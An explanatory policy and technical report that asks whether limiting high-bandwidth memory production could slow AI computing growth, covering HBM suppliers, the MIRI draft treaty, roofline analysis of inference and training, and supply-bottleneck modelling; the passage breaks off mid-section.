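# Limiting high-bandwidth memory to slow the growth of AI computing power

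## What high-bandwidth memory is and why a limit on it is considered

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of thin chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside a processor in the same package. It holds the data the processor works on and delivers it many times faster than the memory modules of an ordinary computer can. Nearly every leading AI accelerator (a chip package built to train and run AI models) depends on HBM. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all of it.

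A government that wanted to slow AI development could try to limit the number or power of accelerators by restricting HBM, which they need. It could cap the amount of HBM made each year or ban the production of faster versions. No government has tried either. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China, but that rule does not limit total production. The main alternative is to limit logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the processors.

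### The parts of an accelerator

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a convenient example because it is the company's newest. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the systems built around it, sold as Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in their first quarter.

Two logic dies sit at the centre of the package. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the logic dies do the accelerator's arithmetic. According to Nvidia, each is as large as the chip-printing process allows, and a fast link lets the two work as one processor with 336 billion transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them in its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

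Eight stacks of HBM4, the current version of the HBM standard, sit beside the logic dies. Each stack has twelve layers of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that phones and laptops use, on top of a base die that passes data between the layers and the processor. The package holds 288 gigabytes, or 36 gigabytes per stack and 3 gigabytes per layer.

Through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the layers. These are vertical copper connections that run through a die to the one above. One die of HBM2, a much older generation, has more than 5,000 of them, according to an Nvidia count cited in Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*. TSVs take up room that could otherwise hold data. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) compared two SK Hynix products and found 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre in its DDR4, a standard memory for PCs and servers, against 0.16 in its HBM3. On those figures,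 a gigabyte of HBM uses nearly twice as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, which matters to everyone else who buys memory.

The logic dies and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Tiny solder joints called microbumps attach the chips to it. The interposer sits on a package substrate, whose coarser wiring leads down to solder balls and the circuit board. Joining logic dies and HBM stacks in one package is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

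Nvidia sells these GPUs mostly by the rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 GPUs with a total of 576 stacks of HBM4. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, calculated that this rate requires about 576,000 stacks a month for this one product line.

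### Where the bandwidth comes from

Engineers describe a memory by its capacity, meaning how many gigabytes it holds, and its bandwidth, meaning how many bytes it can deliver each second. Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the rate at which each wire carries bits, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. Silicon Almanac does the sum for a DDR5 module, the kind that plugs into the circuit board of a present-day PC or server, and for an HBM4 stack running at the speed in the published standard:

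- DDR5 module: 64 bits × 6.4 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 51.2 gigabytes per second
- HBM4 stack: 2,048 bits × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second

The stack is 40 times as fast as the module because it has 32 times as many wires and each wire is a quarter faster.

The memory has to sit in the same package as the processor because so many wires connect the two. Even HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs more than 1,000 wires between each stack and the processor, and Patel and colleagues explain that neither a circuit board nor a package substrate can carry wiring that dense. An interposer can, because its wires run roughly ten times closer together than a substrate's. The wires can also be short, which reduces energy use and delay. In packages with HBM2, the gap between stack and processor was under a tenth of a millimetre.

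Although HBM gets its speed from the width of its connection, it needs stacking to fit a useful amount of memory into a small footprint. The memory has to sit right at the edge of the logic die, and designers reserve two of the die's four edges for links to the outside. Once memory fills the other two edges, any more has to be stacked on top.

Makers sell stacks that run faster than the standard requires. Nvidia puts Rubin's total memory bandwidth at up to 22 terabytes per second, which works out to 2.75 terabytes per second for each of its eight stacks. The total is 2.8 times that of Blackwell, Nvidia's previous line of GPUs. Rubin's logic dies can perform up to 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, but only while data keeps arriving.

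Other kinds of memory have drawbacks. SRAM, which designers build into the logic die, is faster than high-bandwidth memory but takes far too much area to hold a large AI model. DDR memory is cheap and dense but slow.

### Who makes it and who buys it

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) estimates each maker's share of HBM revenue by quarter. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

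| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein made the estimate indirectly, by matching South Korean export statistics by province to the places where each company works. Samsung told investors in October that its share of HBM appeared to have caught up with its share of all DRAM, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*. Counterpoint puts that DRAM share at 38% for the third quarter and expects Samsung to be the largest HBM supplier in 2027, according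 to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

The two Korean companies together had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so no cap on production could work without South Korea, whichever company is ahead. The Chinese company CXMT could become a fourth maker of HBM. It had about 9% of the whole DRAM market in the third quarter, and Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was expanding its HBM capacity.

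TSMC makes no DRAM, but it manufactures the logic dies for the leading accelerators and joins them to the memory. It also offers to make base dies for HBM4, which are part of the memory stack itself.

HBM has almost as few buyers as sellers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took almost the entire supply in the second half of 2025. It also estimates that Nvidia's share of world consumption rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still the largest source of demand in August 2026 and that Google's demand was growing fastest. Broadcom, which helps other companies design chips, buys the HBM for Google's TPU and Meta's MTIA accelerator, whereas Amazon buys its HBM directly to save money.

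### Why memory and not some other part

People who want to slow AI through its hardware look for an input that is scarce, that few firms make, and that has little use elsewhere. Scarcity matters because a cap on something plentiful has no effect unless it is very low. If few firms make the input, there are fewer companies to regulate and fewer factories to inspect. If it has few other uses, limiting it does less harm to people outside AI.

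Few companies make HBM, but production of logic chips is at least as concentrated, since TSMC alone makes nearly all the relevant processors. The stronger argument for limiting memory is that HBM has few uses outside AI. Epoch AI finds that it goes almost exclusively into AI products, whereas the four big AI chip designers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and similar products. Advanced packaging is as specialised as HBM, and it was the tightest part of the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC expanded its capacity and the shortage then moved to memory. The scarcest part can change within a year, so current data are needed to tell whether it is still memory.

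New suppliers could not quickly undo a limit on memory. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start operating, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Finished HBM stacks have little use outside AI, but the production lines that make them can also make ordinary DRAM. Memory makers convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM mainly by adding the tools that form TSVs and microbumps, and they can switch production back. According to a TrendForce analysis that 권 cites, SK Hynix had trouble getting its HBM4 through a customer's tests in 2026 and switched part of the capacity to ordinary server and mobile memory. A cap on HBM would probably also shift capacity to ordinary memory, but some of that memory would go to AI servers, which use ordinary DRAM too.

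### What has been proposed

One detailed plan that extends to HBM factories is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) gives the treaty's full text with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of AI models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The coalition would also move into monitored facilities every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator several years older than Rubin.

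Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would monitor the making of AI chips from the start, covering the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips until monitoring was possible. Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues intend this power to guard against breakout, in which a country builds up a large capacity for making chips, leaves the agreement and reaches superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Their limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses.

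The annual limit in Article VI applies to finished AI chips, and the article sets no separate limit on HBM. The chip limit is also a supporting measure in a treaty that relies mainly on restricting training, research and the use of chips. A cap on HBM without those restrictions would reduce the total computing power available but leave companies free to use the rest as they chose, including to train the models that worry the cap's supporters.

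Memory appears in two other places in the draft. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could tell an AI chip from, say, a smartphone processor partly by its large HBM capacity. Article VII would also let the technical body restrict the memory bandwidth at which installed chips run, to separate permitted inference (running a finished model) from forbidden training. Unlike a limit on production, this restriction could apply to chips that already exist.

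The commentary also considers a ban on making any new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because the chips can bring benefits. They describe Taiwan as a complication for any such agreement, since TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and Taiwan's international position is delicate. A limit on memory would shift the diplomacy somewhat toward South Korea and the United States, although TSMC would still do most of the packaging.

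### Three kinds of limit

Three measures need separate names, because they act on different things:

- A volume cap is a limit on how much HBM the makers may produce in a year. Suppose that a cap halved the supply for Rubin, and that Nvidia kept to eight stacks for each GPU. At the December 2026 rate, monthly output would fall from about 72,000 GPUs to 36,000.
- A generation freeze is a ban on making HBM more advanced than a stated specification. The makers could sell as many stacks of the permitted kind as they liked. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell line, has the same 288 gigabytes as Rubin but uses the older HBM3E, and Nvidia's own comparison implies a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second instead of 22. A freeze at HBM3E would have kept Rubin close to the lower figure, unless its designers had found room for more stacks.
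- A logic cap is a limit on logic wafers, either on all leading-edge wafers or only on those used for AI accelerators. The broad version would fall on phones and PCs as well. The narrow version would spare them, but regulators would have to know what each wafer was for.

The examples for the two memory limits are simple arithmetic based on current products, not forecasts of what companies would do. Nvidia could respond to a volume cap by building all 72,000 GPUs with four stacks each. The number of accelerators would stay the same, but each would hold half as much data and receive it half as fast. Counting chips would therefore not show the cap's effect. A better measure is usable compute, the AI work that installed chips can do after accounting for the time they lose waiting for memory. The first test of any limit is how much usable compute it prevents.

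The second test is how much harm the limit would do, and to whom. AI companies and their customers would bear some of the harm under all three measures, since the purpose is to reduce what they can do. Others could gain or lose. According to CSIS, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers, retailers, telecommunications companies and others asked the Trump administration in June 2026 to act on the shortage of memory chips, which they blamed on demand from AI data centres. If a cap on HBM returned factory capacity to ordinary DRAM, those industries might gain, whereas a cap on all leading-edge logic wafers would leave phone and PC makers competing for fewer processors.

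Memory makers would lose HBM sales under a limit, but they also sell ordinary DRAM. Bernstein's estimates of HBM revenue for Samsung and SK Hynix total $16.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The whole DRAM market took in nearly $200 billion that quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网, and revenue from ordinary DRAM was growing faster than revenue from HBM.

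## How memory limits the work an AI chip can do

An AI accelerator moves numbers from memory to the logic die and does arithmetic with them. It can usually fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so its speed depends on whichever activity is slower. Less HBM, or slower HBM, therefore slows only the work in which moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. This is the case for most text generation with a finished model, but much less so for pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when the model learns from a huge body of text.

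### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out which side is slower. It needs two numbers for the chip, its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, and one for the task. The number for the task is its arithmetic intensity: how many arithmetic operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The rule is:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

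If a task needs 5 operations per byte and the memory delivers 10 trillion bytes per second, the chip can do at most 50 trillion operations per second, however fast its arithmetic circuits are. This limit rises in proportion to the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays there.

The corner of the roof is the crossover point, which equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. Supercomputer engineers also call it the machine balance, as in ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of course slides from Argonne National Laboratory. Tasks with an intensity below this point are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

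For Nvidia's Rubin, Nvidia's specification page now lists a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, less than the 22 that the company announced earlier. It lists 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each, and 4 quadrillion on 16-bit numbers. The crossover points follow by division:

- 8-bit: 17,500 trillion ÷ 19.2 trillion ≈ 911 operations per byte
- 16-bit: 4,000 trillion ÷ 19.2 trillion ≈ 208 operations per byte

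If Rubin had half the bandwidth, its 8-bit crossover would double to about 1,823 operations per byte. Work below 911 operations per byte would run at half its former speed, work above 1,823 would not slow, and work in between would slow by less than half.

The roofline model gives an upper limit on a chip's speed, and real chips run somewhat below it. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter by researchers then at Google DeepMind in the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak. If a chip could not do arithmetic while moving data to or from memory, a task would take up to twice as long as the model predicts.

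### Decode: producing the answer

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first reads the prompt, in a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must finish one token before it can start the next.

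During decode, the chip has to read the model's weights from HBM for every token. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte, compared with Rubin's crossover of 911. A Rubin GPU serving one user this way could use about 0.2% of its arithmetic speed.

Operators get around this by batching, or producing answers for many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every sequence in the batch, where a sequence is one user's prompt and answer so far. According to *All About Rooflines*, multiplying a batch of B tokens by a D × F table of weights takes 2BDF operations and moves BD + DF + BF numbers. When B is small compared with D and F, almost all the numbers moved are weights, so the chip does about 2B operations per number moved. By this calculation, Rubin needs about 456 sequences in the batch to reach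 its crossover with 8-bit weights. The textbook's figure for an H100 with 16-bit weights is 298.

However, batching does not help with the other large item the chip has to read, the KV cache. This cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far, so that the model does not have to recompute them. The chip rereads the whole cache for each new token, and each user has a separate one, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out. Doubling the batch doubles both the cache traffic and the arithmetic that uses it, so the chip still does little arithmetic per byte it reads from the cache.

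Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of the cache in bytes for one sequence of 16-bit numbers:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last 2 is for the bytes in each number. Heads are parallel copies of the mechanism a model uses to look back at earlier text. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. The older GPT-3, which stores far more for each token, would need 618 gigabytes at the longer length. Designers have since found several ways to shrink the cache.

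Reading the weights and cache keeps decode's intensity well below the crossover in most conditions. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled the limits of decode for Nvidia Research. With 32 users at once, they found an intensity of about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Their baseline chip, which resembles half of a Blackwell GPU, has a crossover of about 560 operations per byte. With very small batches, the modelled chip used 1% or less of its main arithmetic capacity.

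They also found exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V3, which became compute-bound with large batches and short contexts. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. If each token uses 8 of 256 blocks, a batch of 320 tokens gives each block an average of only 10 to process, so the chip does less computation per weight it reads than it would in a model that uses all its weights for every token. But DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its KV cache heavily, which leaves room for much bigger batches. Decode therefore strongly tends to be memory-bound, but a well-run service with many short conversations can avoid this limit.

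### Prefill and pretraining

In prefill the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can process all the tokens together and use each weight thousands of times per read. For example, when one Rubin GPU runs Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on a prompt of 8,192 tokens, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes 3.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic, two operations per weight for each token, takes at least 66 milliseconds. At half the memory bandwidth, the reading would take 7.3 milliseconds and still finish long before the arithmetic.

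*FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), found that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill in the Chinese model Qwen3. It also found that mixtures of experts have been bringing prefill closer to being limited by memory. Most services nevertheless need much more hardware for decode. DeepSeek, for example, uses ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill, according to Davies and colleagues.

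In pretraining, as in prefill, the chip can process many tokens in parallel because the text already exists. *All About Rooflines* describes an example run that spreads 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens over 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. Multiplying that many tokens by an 8,192 × 8,192 table of weights, with one byte per number, takes roughly 6,500 operations per byte. That is far above Rubin's crossover. Halving the bandwidth would double the crossover, but 6,500 would still be above it.

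Besides large multiplications, pretraining includes other work that moves data through HBM at each step, according to Patel and colleagues. The chip writes out the intermediate results of every layer and reads them back to work out how each weight should change. It also stores those changes and the running statistics that the training method keeps about each weight. Some of these operations do little arithmetic per byte and are memory-bound. Patel and colleagues conclude that training is "more often compute bound", but slow memory could still slow training somewhat.

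### What capacity adds

An accelerator's memory must first hold the model's weights, and the space left over sets the size of the batch:

largest batch = (capacity − weights) ÷ KV cache per sequence

Because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, a modest change in capacity can make a large difference to the batch size. Nvidia's H200 datasheet (2024) provides an example. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, about three-quarters more than the 80 in the usual H100. With 8-bit weights, Llama 2 70B takes up about 70 gigabytes, which leaves about 10 gigabytes free on the H100 and 71 on the H200, roughly seven times as much. In Nvidia's tests of the model on a single GPU, the H100 ran a batch of 8 and the H200 ran a batch of 32.

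Long conversations use up the free space quickly. Davies and colleagues calculate that one user of Llama 3 405B with 64,000 tokens of context needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache, and that 32 such users need 504 gigabytes, more than the model's weights. In their model, a system of 128 chips produces at most 337,000 tokens per second for users with 4,000 tokens of context, and at most 16,000 for users with 128,000. Models that reason at length before answering create long contexts, so operators have had to serve them in smaller batches, which Patel and colleagues say makes each answer more expensive.

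When a model does not fit on one chip, operators divide it among several. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer, which takes time.

### A worked example

The figures below are calculations from published specifications, not measurements. They assume that one Rubin GPU runs Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, which take up 70 gigabytes, and that it reads its memory at full speed with no other delays. They also assume that every sequence is 8,192 tokens long and has a 16-bit KV cache of 2.68 gigabytes.

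The weights take up 70 of the GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 218 for caches, enough for 81 sequences. To produce one token for each sequence, the GPU reads the weights and 217 gigabytes of cache, which takes 15 milliseconds at 19.2 terabytes per second. Multiplying by the weights takes only about 0.65 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The GPU produces 81 tokens every 15 milliseconds, or about 5,400 per second. With a single sequence, it would produce about 260 per second.

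| Memory on the GPU | Sequences that fit | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 81 | 15.0 ms | 5,400 | 67 |
| Half the bandwidth | 81 | 29.9 ms | 2,700 | 33 |
| Half the capacity | 27 | 7.4 ms | 3,600 | 135 |
| Half of both | 27 | 14.8 ms | 1,800 | 67 |

Halving the GPU's memory bandwidth halves its output, while halving its memory capacity cuts output by only one-third. The smaller capacity shrinks the batch by two-thirds, but the GPU then has fewer caches to read at each step, so each remaining user gets faster answers. The other 54 users need another GPU.

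Cutting memory capacity has a much larger effect when the model barely fits. With 16-bit weights, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which leaves room for 55 sequences on a Rubin GPU with its full memory but would leave room for only one on a GPU with half the capacity.

The last row of the table shows a GPU with four stacks of HBM instead of eight. Its memory is halved, but its output falls by two-thirds because it still has to hold and read a full copy of the weights. An operator could avoid part of that loss by splitting one copy of the model between two such GPUs. The pair would have the same total capacity and bandwidth as one full GPU and would produce about 5,400 tokens per second, minus the output lost while they exchange results. Output in decode therefore depends mainly on the total amount of HBM and hardly at all on how many logic dies share it.

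Delays between chips also reduce the effect of memory bandwidth on speed. Davies and colleagues found that a large system with four times the bandwidth produced answers only about three times as fast, because the chips still had to wait for one another. By the same reasoning, halving a large system's bandwidth would cut its speed by somewhat less than half.

In pretraining, by contrast, halving the bandwidth would not slow the large multiplications that make up most of the work, according to the roofline. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 Rubin GPUs would need about 10.4 days to do as many, assuming it ran at 40% of its 8-bit peak, an ordinary level of efficiency.

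Halving the memory capacity would probably not stop the run either. If the weights and their training statistics take 16 bytes per weight, a common allowance, they come to about 1.1 terabytes, and the 1,000 GPUs would still have 144 terabytes in total. Engineers would have less room for intermediate results, so they might have to recompute some of them or divide the model among more chips, both of which take extra time.

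### A comparison of two real chips

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 is a partial test of how much memory limits a chip's work, because the H200 is "basically the same silicon" with better memory, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT*. The H200 has 76% more memory capacity and 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100.

In the inference tests of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the H200 was 45% faster than the H100 at running Llama 2 70B. Nvidia says a special cooling system alone made the H200 up to 14% faster, so better memory may account for a speed-up of as little as 27%. Nvidia's product page claims that the H200 runs the same model 1.9 times as fast as the H100 under other conditions. In the MLPerf training tests, the H200 was only 14% faster, according to an Nvidia statement quoted by Wccftech.

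We can use the training result to estimate roughly how much slower memory would lengthen training. If the whole 14% came from bandwidth, about 40% of the H100's training time was memory-bound. Halving the bandwidth would double the memory-bound time and make the run about 40% longer. The example run on Rubin would then take nearly 15 days instead of 10.4.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The H200's extra capacity probably produced some of the gain, so the true slowdown would be smaller. But a large cut in bandwidth would make some compute-bound operations memory-bound, which would increase the slowdown. Rubin also balances arithmetic and memory differently from the H100. Still, a loss between zero and 40% seems a better guess for pretraining than the zero loss that the roofline gives for large multiplications alone.

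### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, companies train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the training software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The model generates the text of each attempt, called a rollout, through decode. The weight adjustment, called the policy update, processes the finished text in parallel, as pretraining does.

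Rollouts take up most of the training time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts their share at 70–80% in typical tasks, and *NgramRL* (2026) reports that they can exceed 70% of each step. If rollouts are fully memory-bound and take 70–80% of the time, halving the bandwidth makes the whole run 70–80% longer, which is nearly as large as the 100% increase for decode alone.

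In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how enlarging the batch on fixed hardware at the Chinese company Tencent affected the time taken by rollouts, which collect the model's responses, and by policy updates. In one set of runs, collecting four times as many responses took only 1.74 times as long, because more sequences shared each reading of the weights. In another, collecting twice as many responses took 1.53 times as long, while the time for the policy update slightly more than doubled. The smaller batches had left arithmetic capacity idle during rollouts but not during updates.

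The results also mean a company short of bandwidth could recover some speed by using larger batches. On the same hardware, training with the best batch size reached the target score in 8.4 hours instead of 11.9. With batches larger than that, the model learned less from each response, and the time rose to more than 14 hours. Larger batches also need more memory for KV caches, so they help less when memory capacity is scarce too.

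A few very long rollouts can hold up the rest. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) found in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* that attempts at the same problem by the same model could differ tenfold in length. As the short ones finish, the batch shrinks, until the GPU is reading all the weights for only a handful of long sequences. Extra chips do not help much at this point. *Fast LLM Post-training* reports that doubling the GPUs for rollouts made training only 1.2–1.3 times as fast, because it still had to wait for the slowest rollout. Faster memory helps directly. Li, Nie and colleagues found that adding high-bandwidth accelerators to a mixed group shortened the wait for the longest attempts.

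Memory capacity also limits this work. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, a GPU that handles both rollouts and updates has to hold the weights, training statistics several times the size of the weights, intermediate results, and a generation system with its own KV cache. Large companies often run rollouts and updates on separate groups of chips, which reduces the memory each chip needs, but the rollouts are still memory-bound.

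Some of the time spent on reinforcement learning does not depend on memory. For instance, when a model writes code, it has to wait while another computer runs and tests it. The estimate of 70–80% is therefore probably too high for tasks with long waits like this.

### Arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

Decode has become more dependent on memory partly because chip designers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a bandwidth of 2.04 terabytes per second, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026). The B200, from 2024, has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Halving the 8-bit figures in Davies and colleagues and in CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives it a 16-bit speed of 2,250 to 2,500 trillion operations per second. Between the two chips, arithmetic speed grew seven- to eightfold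 and bandwidth about fourfold. Memory capacity grew least, by a factor of 2.4, from 80 gigabytes on the larger version of the A100 to 192 gigabytes on the B200.

The crossover for 16-bit work therefore rose from about 153 operations per byte to roughly 300, so an operator needs a batch about twice as large to keep the newer chip busy. Rubin continues the trend at 8-bit precision, with 3.5 times the B200's arithmetic speed but only 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. The trend reverses at 16-bit precision because Nvidia put most of Rubin's extra arithmetic capacity into lower precisions.

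Arithmetic speed has also outpaced memory over longer periods. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that, in chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took 3.29–3.41 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about elevenfold in five years, while memory capacity and bandwidth grow less than threefold. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, although their arithmetic figures are for 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely uses. They expect the gap to keep growing.

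Adding memory to AI chips has relieved the memory bottleneck only temporarily. Patel and colleagues argue that each time memory increases, developers build larger models with longer contexts and stop using memory-saving techniques. If high-bandwidth memory were limited, developers would presumably start using those techniques again.

### How the loss would fall on different work

A cap on HBM could reduce the number of chips made rather than the bandwidth of each one. If it halved the supply for Rubin, Nvidia could make either about 36,000 GPUs a month with full memory or 72,000 with half the memory.

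The choice would make little difference for decode. In the worked example, 36,000 GPUs with full memory could produce about 195 million tokens per second, and 72,000 GPUs with half the memory could at best match that by working in pairs. Either way, the new chips would produce about half as many tokens as they would have without the cap.

The thinner design would be much better for pretraining. As many logic dies would be available as before the cap, and each would lose 0% to roughly 30% of its speed, with the upper figure equivalent to a training run taking 40% longer. Pretraining capacity would fall by half only if Nvidia kept using eight stacks. However, buyers of the thinner design would have to pay for twice as many logic dies to get the same decode output, so it would appeal mainly to companies that cared a great deal about pretraining.

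Scarce memory would therefore restrict the use of finished models and reinforcement learning the most. It would be less useful to a government that feared very large pretraining runs. The example run, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is six times the ceiling in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 1,000 GPUs with half their bandwidth could still complete it in about two weeks. The case for limiting memory looks stronger if Patel and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning is now the main driver of AI progress, since companies could not sustain the pace of that progress just by adding logic dies.

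## Judging whether memory is the scarce part

A cap on HBM reduces the number of accelerators only if it allows fewer to be built than the supply of other inputs does. Regulators would therefore need to know which input is scarcest when the cap takes effect, and by how much.

### The fixed-proportions model

An accelerator of a given design needs a set amount of each input, and extra supplies of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Economists call this production in fixed proportions. It gives a simple formula for output:

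accelerators made = min(logic supply ÷ logic per accelerator, packaging supply ÷ packaging per accelerator, HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator)

The example below uses invented supply figures for an accelerator built like Rubin, with two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Each month, suppliers can make 200,000 logic dies and 640,000 stacks of HBM, and package 90,000 accelerators.

| Situation | Logic allows | Packaging allows | HBM allows | Accelerators made |
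|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Cap of 700,000 stacks | 100,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Cap of 480,000 stacks | 100,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Packaging shortage, no cap | 100,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Packaging shortage, cap of 480,000 stacks | 100,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |

The cap of 700,000 stacks does nothing because the makers cannot produce that many. The cap of 480,000 cuts output by a quarter when HBM is the scarcest input, but it has no effect during the packaging shortage, when the packaging lines can use only 400,000 stacks.

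*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, applies the same reasoning to real products. Nvidia's H200 has six stacks of HBM3E and its B200 has eight. Building 100,000 H200s for China would use 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. If memory makers could not produce any more stacks, those 75,000 B200s would not be built. IFP treats this as the largest possible loss, since supply is never completely fixed.

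Designers can also change the proportions by changing the product. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that some customers wanted HBM with fewer layers so that they could get more stacks, and build more accelerators, from the same amount of memory. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company saw a move from 12 layers to 8 as possible. Customers would have little reason to ask for fewer layers if memory were plentiful.

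### How much of each input AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM by value and over 90% of its CoWoS packaging capacity. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made in 3- to 5-nanometre processes).

No company publishes these shares, so Epoch works them out from proxies, which are known figures that stand in for unknown ones. It estimates the world supply of each input differently:

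- For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up to include other manufacturers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue was $8.01 billion. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the capacity.
- For HBM, it uses Micron's public estimates of the whole market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. To split these by quarter, it divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share.
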